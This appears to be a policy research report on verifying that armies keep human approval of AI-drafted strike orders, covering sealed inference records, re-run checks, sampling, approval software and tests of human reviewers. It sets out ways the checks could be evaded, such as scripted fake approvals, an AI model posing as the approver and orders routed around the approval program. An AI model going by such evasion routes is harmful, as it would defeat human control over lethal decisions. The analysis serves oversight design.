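New tools may fill some of these gaps. Engineers have proposed meters inside AI chips that would count operations, and cryptographic proofs of how a developer trained a model. Ansari reviews 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least ready. He cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Most of the 20 concern training, and he finds almost nothing in the literature on mechanisms for governing inference.

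### A significant quantity for AI

The IAEA can judge how serious a loss of plutonium is because it estimates that about eight kilograms could be enough for a nuclear bomb. An AI inspectorate would need a similar yardstick to judge whether 150 missing chips matter.

One candidate comes from a draft treaty against superintelligence. Its notes, If Anyone Builds It's *Article V Chip Consolidation*, set the limit at sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips or the equivalent, and any larger cluster would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen chips would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, the level at which oversight of training would begin, and two years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24. Few private individuals own that many. According to the notes, a centre with 100,000 chips is easy to locate and one with 10,000 probably is too, but below 100 the search may become quite difficult.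 Under this limit, the 150 missing chips would be serious, since they could make a cluster more than nine times the permitted size.

A threshold set in computing power goes out of date quickly, because the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling as developers find better methods and data. Eight kilograms of plutonium, by contrast, are no more useful to a bomb-maker today than when the IAEA chose that figure. Estimates of how fast the computing requirement falls vary enormously. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a factor of two to six per year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten, with an 80% chance that the factor is between two and fifty, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher estimate still.

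Epoch AI's best guess is that training methods become ten times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that sixteen chips would need two years to train today would take them about a week two years from now. It would take six months at the slow end of Epoch AI's range and seven hours at the fast end. Epoch AI also discusses evidence that better methods help large training runs more than small ones, so a small cluster may improve more slowly. The treaty notes allow for lowering the threshold to eight chips, which would offset less than four months of progress at the best-guess rate.

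A more basic problem with using this yardstick for a deployment rule is that it measures training. Barnett points out that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Running models is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025), as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, estimates that algorithms improve about threefold a year. A drone that carries its own model does not need a data centre.

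A better unit for a human-oversight rule might be the number of weapons that can fire without approval. Under Nitze's test, negotiators would ask how many of these would change the military balance. One drone would not, but several thousand might. Monthly checks make some sense for plutonium because it takes time to turn into bomb parts. But a drone that waits for approval may need only a new setting or a software update to fire without it, and no inspectorate can visit every few minutes. Inspectors might therefore have to count every armed drone that new software could convert, which may be most of them.

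Any number of inspections that negotiators choose will be partly political. In the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how many inspections to allow. According to an article in War on the Rocks, neither side's number came from a seismologist, and each reflected how much doubt that government would accept. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which would have needed intrusive inspection.

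### The case against the analogy

Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) argues that methods like the IAEA's would fail because AI is intangible, general-purpose software. Other critics have since raised more objections, some of which are stronger than others against a human-oversight rule.

One objection is that AI has no clear border between civilian and military use. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) contrasts it with nuclear technology, where a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing spent fuel, neither of which, according to the article, has a peaceful purpose. That overstates the contrast, since France reprocesses spent fuel commercially. Still, inspectors can infer a good deal about what uranium is for by measuring its enrichment, and no measurement of a chip would let them do the same. Uppsala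 University (2026) observes that one cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons, so inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous instead of whether a substance is present. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that an inspector must be as capable as an AI system to judge its capabilities, which is not true of counting centrifuges. Skilled people would also be hard to hire. According to Uppsala University, nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

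This objection is weaker against a human-oversight rule than against a ban on dangerous models, because an inspector checking whether a person approved a strike does not need to know how capable the model was.

The objection about copying is harder to answer. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, points out that people can copy technical knowledge without limit, whereas nuclear technology depends on scarce materials found in particular places. Companies also have commercial reasons to spread their models widely. The critics are right about model weights, as the failure of the material balance shows.

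Private companies run many nuclear power plants, and governments pass their safeguards obligations on to these companies by law. Governments could do the same with the private companies that, as critics note, develop most AI. States usually operate armed drones themselves, so they can hardly blame a supplier for how their soldiers use them.

The strongest objection to using nuclear inspection tools on AI is that misuse leaves no physical signature. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* says that software "leaves nothing to weigh or count". A strike can involve the same drone and missile, and leave the same crater, whether a person considered it carefully or nobody looked at it.

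Defenders of the analogy usually answer that it does not have to be close. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and found that many of their uses of it do not depend on similarity. It is useful, for example, to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and were expanded later. Baker goes further, arguing that with enough preparation, verifying AI agreements need be no harder than the verification already achieved in nuclear arms control, though his argument covers only training.

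Krawec makes the most practical reply. She observes that critics usually reject the IAEA as a whole organization, and that this is little evidence against its individual tools. Chips can be given serial numbers whether or not AI is like uranium. The weakness of this reply is that the IAEA's tools support one another. A seal is useful because someone has measured the container's contents, and swab samples can reveal what the accounting records conceal. Without equivalents of those measurements and swabs, an AI inspectorate will learn less from seals and records than the IAEA does.

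### Chemical and biological weapons

The OPCW, which its founders modelled on the IAEA, has enforced the Chemical Weapons Convention since it took effect in 1997. Industry needs many of the chemicals that can go into weapons, so the convention sorts them by risk, and inspectors concentrate on the most dangerous. An AI treaty could likewise have inspectors examine armed drones closely and software that schedules fuel deliveries very little. It would have to revise its list more often, though. Uppsala University notes that the chemical procedures of 1997 still largely hold, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

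The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly kept developing biological weapons after joining it. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States later rejected a proposed verification method because it might have exposed proprietary information. Help Net Security gives further reasons why the convention still lacks a working verification system: too many parties have a stake in it, the ability to do the research has spread widely, and the same technology has civilian and military uses. All of these obstacles also apply to inspecting AI.

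Defectors exposed the Soviet programme. Something similar happened with Iran, even though Iran had inspectors. Wasil and colleagues report that an Iranian opposition group revealed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002 and that IAEA inspections followed, although *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) credits the agency with uncovering the undeclared facilities. The inspectors' instruments were still very important, because they allowed the agency to confirm an accusation made by the government's enemies. Instruments could confirm much less about human oversight, so an inspectorate would depend even more on operators and engineers who are willing to talk. The United Nations brief lists whistleblower protection as a method of verification, and for human oversight rules it may be more useful than most of the hardware.

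## Checking AI systems that run in declared data centres

Inspectors would have their best chance of verifying human oversight at a data centre that the state has declared and lets them enter. Suppose an army uses a large model at such a site to draft strike orders for drones, and a treaty requires an officer to approve each order before it leaves the building. To check compliance, inspectors would need to know what the model produced and where that output went.

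*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed plan for checking how a state uses its AI data centres. The paper estimates that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that states could after about five years of serious effort. This fairly hopeful estimate is based on deliberately difficult assumptions, including that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work and that the treaty covers that work.

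### From a declared plan to a random check

The plan works in four steps.

1. The state declares an inference plan. This gives the hash of the model, lists the hardware that will run it, and limits what different users may ask for and how much computing they may use. The inspectorate checks the plan against the treaty. For the strike orders, the plan would also have to include the program that asks the officer for approval.
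2. While the system runs, hardware at the site makes a cryptographic commitment for each use. This is a sealed digital record, which fixes the data now and lets the state reveal them later in a way that exposes any change. The sealed data form an inference transcript, containing at least the model's hash, what went into the model and what came out. The inspectorate receives the seals, and the state keeps the transcripts.
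3. Some time later, the inspectorate picks seals at random.
4. The state sends the matching transcripts and the model to a neutral data centre that both sides have helped to build and secure. Computers there confirm that the transcripts match their seals, run the model again on the same inputs and compare the outputs. The inspectorate learns only whether the records passed.

The state has to seal all its records before it learns which ones the inspectorate will pick, so it can't alter only those. If the army later edits the transcript of an unapproved order, the transcript will no longer match its seal. If the army seals a false output, re-running the system will give a different one. The army might do better to keep the order out of the sealed records altogether, so the hardware that makes the seals has to capture all of the system's activity.

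An army will not want to hand over its orders while an operation is under way. Harack and colleagues therefore allow for a delay before checking, which the parties could change over the life of the agreement. With a delay, however, the inspectorate might learn of an unapproved strike only months after it killed someone. The checks could instead run on the state's own machines as the model works, and block any output that breaks the plan. This catches breaches in time, but it slows the model somewhat and puts the inspectorate's tests on hardware where the state could study them.

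### Why deployment is harder to govern

Harack and colleagues give four reasons why governing deployment is generally harder than governing development. First, people use models in many places, on many kinds of equipment and for many purposes, so the same output can be legal in one setting and illegal in another. For example, a security tester and a criminal might make the same request to search software for weaknesses. Second, records of use contain more private and secret information than records of training. Third, even a little use can be dangerous, for instance if it helps someone make a biological weapon, so inspectors need to examine a large share of all use. Fourth, most methods for proving that a model ran as claimed are many times slower than running the model.

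The plan addresses secrecy with the neutral data centre and cost with random checks. But random checks are a poor way to find a handful of dangerous uses, and a re-run does not supply the missing context, such as whether an officer approved a strike order, because the text of the order is the same either way.

### Hardware that both sides could trust

Some piece of equipment has to make the seals, and neither side will want to rely on equipment that the other controls.

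One option is confidential computing, in which a chip runs a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter, and signs a statement of which code it loaded. Leading AI chips already include this feature, so states could start using it fairly soon. But they might not trust it, because nobody can check the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. China might suspect an Nvidia chip of leaking secrets, and the United States might doubt a statement signed by a Huawei one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Ansari also concludes that the technology needs more research before anyone could use it to verify a treaty.

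The other option is to leave the chips alone and record what passes through the cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway for all traffic in and out of a data centre. The gateway hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the inspectorate, along a separate optical fibre. A simple optical splitter gives the state a copy of the signal, so it can confirm that the fibre carries only hashes. Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Nobody has tested the complete device, though its designers expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Someone must also verify that the building has no other connection to the outside.

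*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes both ideas among six layers of verification. Each layer is meant to provide evidence on its own, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. The last column of the table applies the layers to the strike orders.

| Layer | Main weakness | What it could add for an approval rule |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that one side may not trust | Evidence that the approval program was running |
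| Devices that tap the network | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips | A sealed record of the orders |
| Sensors for power use and similar signals | Unsolved technical problems, and a need for separate trusted computers | Almost nothing |
| Whistleblower programmes | Success depends on how many people are in on the secret, and how loyal they are | Reports that approvals were fake |
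| Interviews with staff | People may lie without getting caught | Inconsistent accounts of who approved what |
| National intelligence | Other countries cannot easily check the findings | Intercepted orders to approve everything |

The three layers that rely on people need the least preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the hardware layers until research makes substantial progress. Physical access can make up for some of this because, as Scher and Thiergart point out, inspectors who can enter a data centre often need less sophisticated technology. They also describe a secure processor that would sit beside an existing AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to chips already in use.

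In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a sensor to check a different kind of rule, one that limits what work a chip may do. Kimpson clamped a current probe to one Nvidia chip, recorded the current during permitted work, and built a monitor that flags anything unlike it. The monitor caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among ordinary requests, after a median of three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours. However, the method relies on the baseline recording containing only permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches of permitted work that set the alarm level, the monitor completely missed one form of hidden training, and no alarm revealed the fault. The tests also used a small model and did not include an operator who adapts to the monitor.

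Neither current readings nor compute accounting, a related method, can show whether a person approved an output. In the version of compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart describe, a data centre documents what its chips did and shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a prohibited training run. Suppose a site with 10,000 chips accounts for 99.9% of their time over 30 days, leaving 7,200 chip-hours unexplained. A training run of 10^24 operations, the level that one draft treaty prohibits, takes about 280,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, so a gap of this size would not matter much. But Cankaya and colleagues assume that a chip in a large data centre can produce 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. At that rate, a language model could write about 86 million answers of 600 tokens each in 7,200 chip-hours, and the army would need only one of them to send an unapproved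 order.

### Getting the same answer twice

A re-run is useful only if an honest operator's model gives the same answer both times, and large models often don't. Chips round their sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly, and the order can depend on how many other requests the chip is handling. A tiny difference can change one word and then everything after it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers gave a model the same input 1,000 times, with its random element switched off, and got 80 different outputs. A state that submitted a false transcript could therefore blame rounding when the re-run didn't match.

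The main methods of 2025 allow small differences and check for larger ones. One, TOPLOC, records the 128 largest values from the model's last internal layer and compares them with the values from a re-run. According to Karvonen and colleagues, its standard threshold fails to detect minor changes, such as when an operator uses a compressed version of the model to save money.

DiFR, a checking method tested by its developers, comes in two versions. In the first, the operator and the checker use the same starting number for the model's random choices, so the checker can predict the model's tokens. Over 98% of these predictions are exactly right when the operator is honest. This version adds no work for the operator. After 300 tokens, it could distinguish a heavily compressed model from the declared one almost perfectly (a score above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). But when the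 checker had to allow for different types of chip, it did poorly at detecting a slight change in one model's randomness setting. The second version stores a small fingerprint of the model's internal values. It needed only two tokens to detect the compressed model, and 25–75% less data than earlier fingerprinting methods.

Fingerprints of this kind show that the declared model could have processed a text, but a dishonest operator can write any text, feed it through the model and record fingerprints that match perfectly. This weakness matters for a treaty because an army could do the same to document an order that its model never drafted.

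*IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditing scheme from February, treated exact reproduction as infeasible and aimed instead to prove that a model stayed within a permitted deviation. By June, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) had shown that exact reproduction is usually possible on Nvidia chips without slowing the operator down. The checker has to know the type of chip, the exact weights, how the operator divided the model among chips, the software versions, and how many requests the chips handled together at each step. Most of this stays fixed while the system runs. The number of requests changes, but recording it adds only one number per step.

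With this information, a re-run gives a pass or fail, and the rounding errors are evidence of which hardware and software the operator used. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips on ordinary processors, so the checker does not need the same chips. So far it has reproduced a full run of only one small model. Some compressed models also give varying results because their software does not fix the order in which the chip adds numbers. *Vosti* (September 2026) describes software that guarantees identical results under stated conditions. The software passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but it is slower than standard software at its default settings.

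A zero-knowledge proof could in principle make re-running unnecessary, because it proves mathematically that a computation was correct while keeping the model or the data secret. The obstacle is the time needed to produce the proof, which *TensorCommitments* (2026) puts at minutes per query for large language models. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate for one system of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, after 23 days of preparation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a survey from November, lists seven problems that researchers must still solve before such proofs become practical.

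States would therefore still need a neutral place to re-run the records. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", since a state would have to trust it with both its model weights and its military orders. Exact re-running would at least allow a smaller site. By Cankaya's figures, checking 3,200 answers of ordinary length each day would take roughly 30 server processors. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes re-running recorded work inside confidential-computing hardware, which could replace the neutral site but would bring back the doubts about the chips. The software for re-running has improved a great deal since Harack and colleagues made their five-year estimate, but the gateway and the neutral data centre are still only designs.

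### How many records to re-run

IAEA inspectors do not measure every fuel assembly in a store. They measure a random sample, and choose its size with the formula

n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

N is the number of items in the store, d is the number that a cheat would have to falsify, and b is the chance the agency accepts of missing them all. If inspectors check n items out of N, they miss any particular fake with probability 1 − n/N and all d fakes with probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to b and solving for n gives the formula. The formula is approximate, but Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute*, found that an exact calculation saves at most three samples in the cases that matter for safeguards.

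*IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017) works through the example of a power plant with 100 assemblies of low-enriched uranium, each containing 5.2 kg of uranium-235. The significant quantity is 75 kg, so anyone diverting that much would have to replace at least 15 assemblies with dummies. For this material, the IAEA accepts a 50% chance of missing all the dummies. The sampling formula gives 4.5, so inspectors measure five assemblies. For plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the agency wants a 90% chance of detection.

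Suppose a data centre has sealed a million records, some of them false, and the inspectorate wants a 95% chance of finding at least one false record.

| False records among a million | Records to re-run |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 100 | about 30,000 |
| 10 | about 259,000 |
| 1 | 950,000 |

Papers on AI verification tend to quote figures like those in the top row. Cankaya calculates that 3,200 samples give a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports 0.1% of its records, however many records there are. A sample of that size suits a rule that an operator would have to break often to gain anything. But if the army sent one unapproved order among a million records, 3,200 samples would have about one chance in 300 of including it.

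The IAEA can rely on small samples because a single stolen fuel assembly is not enough for a bomb. But when a single use is enough to break a rule, checking a random sample takes almost as much work as checking every record. Re-running a record is often three to five times faster than the original work, because the checker already has the whole answer and can process it all at once. Even so, re-running 950,000 records would take roughly a fifth to a third of the computing that the site used to write the answers, so the neutral data centre would no longer be small.

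The formula also assumes that checking a false record always exposes it. If re-runs exposed only half of the false records checked, the sample size in the top row would rise to about 6,000. If only one record were false, checking all million would still not give the inspectorate the 95% chance of detection it wants.

Negotiators could tolerate a few breaches, as Nitze's test would allow, and set d accordingly. But that would be hard to defend in public if the treaty is meant to ensure that a person decides on every killing.

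The inspectorate would do better not to treat all records alike. *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* (Jaech and Donoho, 1989) notes that the IAEA formula assumes every item in a group weighs the same, which is often untrue. AI records differ far more in importance than fuel assemblies do in weight. If 2,000 of the million records concern strike orders, the inspectorate could re-run all 2,000 and sample the rest. It should sort the records by something the state cannot easily relabel, such as where on the network the output went, because the army could otherwise file a strike order under fuel deliveries.

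Inspectors can also run quick checks on every record and more demanding ones on a few. The IAEA does something similar with its instruments. In another of Geist's examples, with 200 items, the agency makes six rough measurements to see whether nuclear material is present, three better ones of how much there is, and one precise laboratory analysis. For the strike orders, a program could compare the full list of outgoing orders with the full list of approvals in seconds, and the inspectorate could re-run only a sample. Finding a single missing approval would therefore depend mostly on whether both lists are complete and accurate.

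### Confirming the approval step

To make those lists reliable, the data centre would need an approval program between the model and the drones. The program would hold each order until it received an approval with the officer's digital signature. The approval should contain a hash of the order, so that nobody could reuse it for a different target.

Inspectors could read the program's code or, if it is secret, have trusted software analyse it in the neutral data centre. They would look for any path that releases an order without an approval, such as an emergency mode or a setting that approves low-risk targets automatically. They would then need evidence that the code they checked is the code in use, which confidential computing could provide through the chip's signed statement. Harack and colleagues also describe hardware that stays locked until it receives a signed inference plan, which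 would stop the army from secretly running a different version.

An approval program that works correctly is still no use if orders can bypass it. Inspectors would have to confirm that the drones accept commands only from this program, and that the model has no other way to reach them. This is especially important if the model works as an agent. A gateway that seals all traffic would help, because an order that left the data centre without going through the program would still produce a hash with no matching approval. The army could also run a copy of the model at an undeclared site, which checks at this data centre would not reveal.

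If all this hardware worked, inspectors could confirm that the approval step was in the running code and that no order left the data centre without passing through it. They could check every order in a year rather than a sample. This would be much better evidence than a logbook or a demonstration for visitors.

A re-run would not show who gave the approvals. Approvals come into the data centre from outside, and a re-run uses them without checking their source. The neutral facility would get the same result whether an approval came from the officer, a clerk with a borrowed key, or a script. Harack and colleagues leave systems for identifying users outside the scope of their study. A card reader and a camera at the officer's desk would make the simplest frauds harder.

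The approver might also be another AI model. If that model ran in the declared data centre, its work should appear in the sealed records. But if it ran on a laptop in the officer's quarters, the records would look the same as if the officer had read every order.

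## Checking that the human overseers do their job

A camera at the officer's desk could confirm that a person gave each approval, but inspectors would still have to find out whether that person weighed the decision or just approved cases to clear a queue. They can check whether working conditions allowed for judgment, and they can test the overseers. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends replacing claims that a human is "in the loop" with tests of whether reviewers have the time, expertise, evidence and authority to judge independently.

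### Why people approve wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice, even when other evidence contradicts it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults for it in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, the researchers then gave them advice, some of it wrong, and let them change their answer. They told participants that the advice came from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course might therefore make an operator worse at catching errors.

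*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 people of similar age and education who had done the same task in the original survey. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. Those figures include trials in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%. This is encouraging because the cadets had studied both AI and military decision-making, although the study cannot prove that their training made the difference. The survey took about 12 minutes, so it does not show how people would perform in the seventh hour of a shift, and it did not measure whether they notice dangers that the software fails to mention.

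Other experiments are less encouraging about training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases after a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the rest. The gap was probably wider on the three flawed cases, since the other three recommendations were sound.

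Long experience doesn't remove the bias either. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

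Overseers may perform worse when the software is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who keep getting requests from an AI agent stop paying close attention to them. They also argue that long use of AI weakens the skills needed for oversight. An operator who passes a test may therefore fail it months later.

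Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies. He concluded that people cannot do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look legitimate. He would require government agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. A treaty could require the same of states, so that inspectors would start with test results to check.

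### Eight checks and how to cheat them

Inspectors could combine the checks below. A determined state could fake the evidence for any one check, but to pass them all it would have to keep the fake evidence consistent.

| Check | Warning sign | How a state could fake it | How inspectors could misread it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing against workload | More requests than the people on shift could read | List staff who never work there | A unit with enough staff in peacetime may have far too few in a war |
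| Time per decision | Approvals faster than anyone could read the request | Use a script that waits before it sends each approval | An expert may need only seconds for an easy case |
| Refusal rate | No refusals in thousands of requests | Feed operators obvious rubbish to refuse | Good software may leave little to refuse |
| What the screen showed | A recommendation with no evidence behind it | Install a better screen for the visit | The operator may never have looked at the evidence |
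| Training records | Missing or expired training | Sign off people who never attended | Trained people still follow wrong advice |
| Interviews | Operators who cannot explain recent decisions | Coach them, or have an official sit in | Honest people forget routine decisions |
| Stop drills | A slow stop, or none | Warn the crew beforehand | A crew may obey an order to stop but not notice when a stop is needed |
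| Planted errors | Wrong recommendations that operators approve | Tell operators which ones are tests | The sample may be too small, or the errors too easy |

Suppose a unit's only operator clears 960 requests in an eight-hour shift. Even without breaks, that leaves an average of 30 seconds per request. Inspectors could check whether that is enough by timing experienced reviewers as they do the same work carefully. If a careful check takes two minutes, one person can do 240 in a shift, so the unit needs four operators.

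An average of 30 seconds per decision can be misleading, though. The operator might spend ten seconds on each of 900 routine requests and five and a half minutes on each of the other 60, which may be a sensible way to work if the 900 really were routine. Inspectors would therefore want the time spent on every decision and a log of what the operator opened before making it.

Even complete timings reveal little about the quality of decisions. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants spent an average of 55 seconds per figure, both on those they judged correctly and on those they got wrong. However, people who took longer over the whole task did somewhat better once the researchers allowed for other differences between them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists,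 notes that the evidence on whether time pressure increases automation bias is also mixed.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends examining the reasons for refusals as well as their rate, and warns that frequent corrections do not prove good oversight. People can be wrong to overrule a machine. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting the output of a combat system that, according to Kahn and colleagues, had correctly identified the plane as civilian. Inspectors should also find out what happened to refused requests. If a second officer usually approves them a few minutes later, the first officer has no real power to refuse.

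Inspectors can more easily judge the layout of the screen. Beck and colleagues required some participants to supply the right figure whenever they marked the AI's as wrong, and this small extra effort made them correct the AI less often. If an operator can approve a strike with one click but has to write a paragraph to refuse it, inspectors can report that as a defect without guessing at anyone's state of mind. They can also check whether the operator sees the underlying evidence or only the software's account of it. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that models' written reasoning is becoming less reliable evidence for overseers.

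Interviews would probably work best with a recording of the operator's screen. Inspectors could pick a request the operator approved in the previous week, replay what the operator saw, and ask why they approved it. They could also ask several operators separately when they last refused a request and what happened to them afterwards. Coached operators would give similar answers in similar words, but good training might have the same effect.

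In a stop drill, inspectors tell the operator without warning to halt the machine, and time both the operator's reaction and the machine's. In a harder version, inspectors give no instruction and simulate a reason to stop, such as a bus driving into the target area. Armies would probably allow drills on air defences only in simulation, because halting a real battery could leave a city unprotected.

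### Planting wrong recommendations

The most direct test is to put wrong recommendations among the real ones and count how many the operator catches. For strike orders at a declared data centre, it might work like this:

1. Experts from both sides agree on a library of test cases, some sound and some wrong.
2. The inspectorate picks cases at random and seals its list with a cryptographic commitment.
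3. Software mixes the test cases into the operator's queue.
4. A block further down the line stops any test order that the operator approves.
5. The inspectorate opens its list, and counts both the errors that the operator caught and the sound requests that the operator refused.

Both counts are necessary because an operator who refuses everything will catch every error.

If an operator catches 30 of 40 planted errors (75%), the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 59% to 87%. The true catch rate could plausibly be well above or far below a treaty pass mark of, say, 80%. Catching 300 of 400 would narrow the interval to about 70% to 79%, and the operator would clearly fail. But if one request in a hundred is a planted error, an operator who handles 960 requests a day will need about 42 shifts to see 400 of them. Inspectors could pool the results of ten operators and finish in about four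 days, but the average might then look acceptable even if one operator approves everything.

Planting errors more often would speed up the test but make it less realistic, because people searching for something miss it more often when it is rare. In the experiments on doctors and radiologists, 30% to 50% of the advice was wrong during the test. An operator whose software is wrong one time in a hundred has much less reason to stay alert.

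An operator who scores 75% can also let many wrong requests through. If a tenth of the 960 daily requests were wrong, an operator who caught three-quarters of them would approve 24 wrong ones every day.

A state that controlled the library of errors could largely determine its own score, because some errors are much easier to catch than others. Participants in an experiment by Beck and colleagues caught 82% of simple slips, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules of the task to recognize. At those rates, the same person would catch about 33 of 40 easy errors and 12 of 40 hard ones.

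Armies would hate this test because they would have to let a foreign body put false targets into a working strike system, with only software to prevent a real attack if the operators miss the error. This software also has to recognize the test cases, so a technician at the site might find a way to recognize them too and warn the operators. Running the test on a simulator removes the danger, but then the operators know it is a test.

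### Twenty seconds per target

Reports about Lavender, a system that Israeli intelligence used in Gaza, show how differently insiders can describe the same oversight. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023. One officer said that humans often served as a "rubber stamp". This officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, just to check that the target was male, despite knowing that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

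The Israeli army, the IDF, rejects this account. In a reply to the *Guardian*, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that it was a list of people the army could attack. It added that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. In a fuller statement, updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that an analyst identifies the target, an authorized intelligence officer approves it, and a commander decides whether to strike.

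Both accounts could be largely true, since the army is describing its rules and the officers are describing what some people did in particular weeks. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also finds them partly compatible. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that vetting a target could take from three minutes to five hours. According to its sources, the army had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction but cut this to one at the start of the war, and at times analysts only had to confirm that the target was male. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions within seconds are probably incorrect. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to require in a target. If so, an inspector who tested only the analysts would miss the commanders who set that requirement.

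An inspector who read only the army's procedures would have found nothing wrong. Staffing figures would not have shown how carefully soldiers vetted people either, because the targeting centre had enough staff for either a hasty check or a fairly careful one. The centre had about 300 soldiers early in the war, according to the Washington Post. Vetting all 37,000 people for three minutes each would have taken 1,850 hours, or about six hours per soldier. At an hour each, it would have taken about 123 hours per soldier, which they could have fitted into a few weeks.

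Logs from the analysts' computers would have been more useful. The newspaper's sources said that an analyst could double-click on a prediction to see the information behind it, so a record of clicks would show how often analysts had looked. Senior commanders could not tell from their reports whether a recommendation came from software or from a human source. An inspector could have found this serious weakness in the army's last human step by reading a few of the reports. An inspector could also have compared the number of rejections with the alleged error rate. If about 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, careful analysts should have rejected about 3,700. Analysts who checked only that the target was male would have rejected far fewer.

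### How other industries audit attention

Airports already test their screeners with planted errors. Software inserts fake images of guns and bombs into the X-ray pictures of real bags, records whether the screener spots them, and then reveals the answer. This also helps to keep screeners alert, because they see far more threats than real passengers carry. But good scores on such tests do not guarantee a secure checkpoint. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover US government testers had got mock weapons or explosives past airport security in 67 of 70 attempts.

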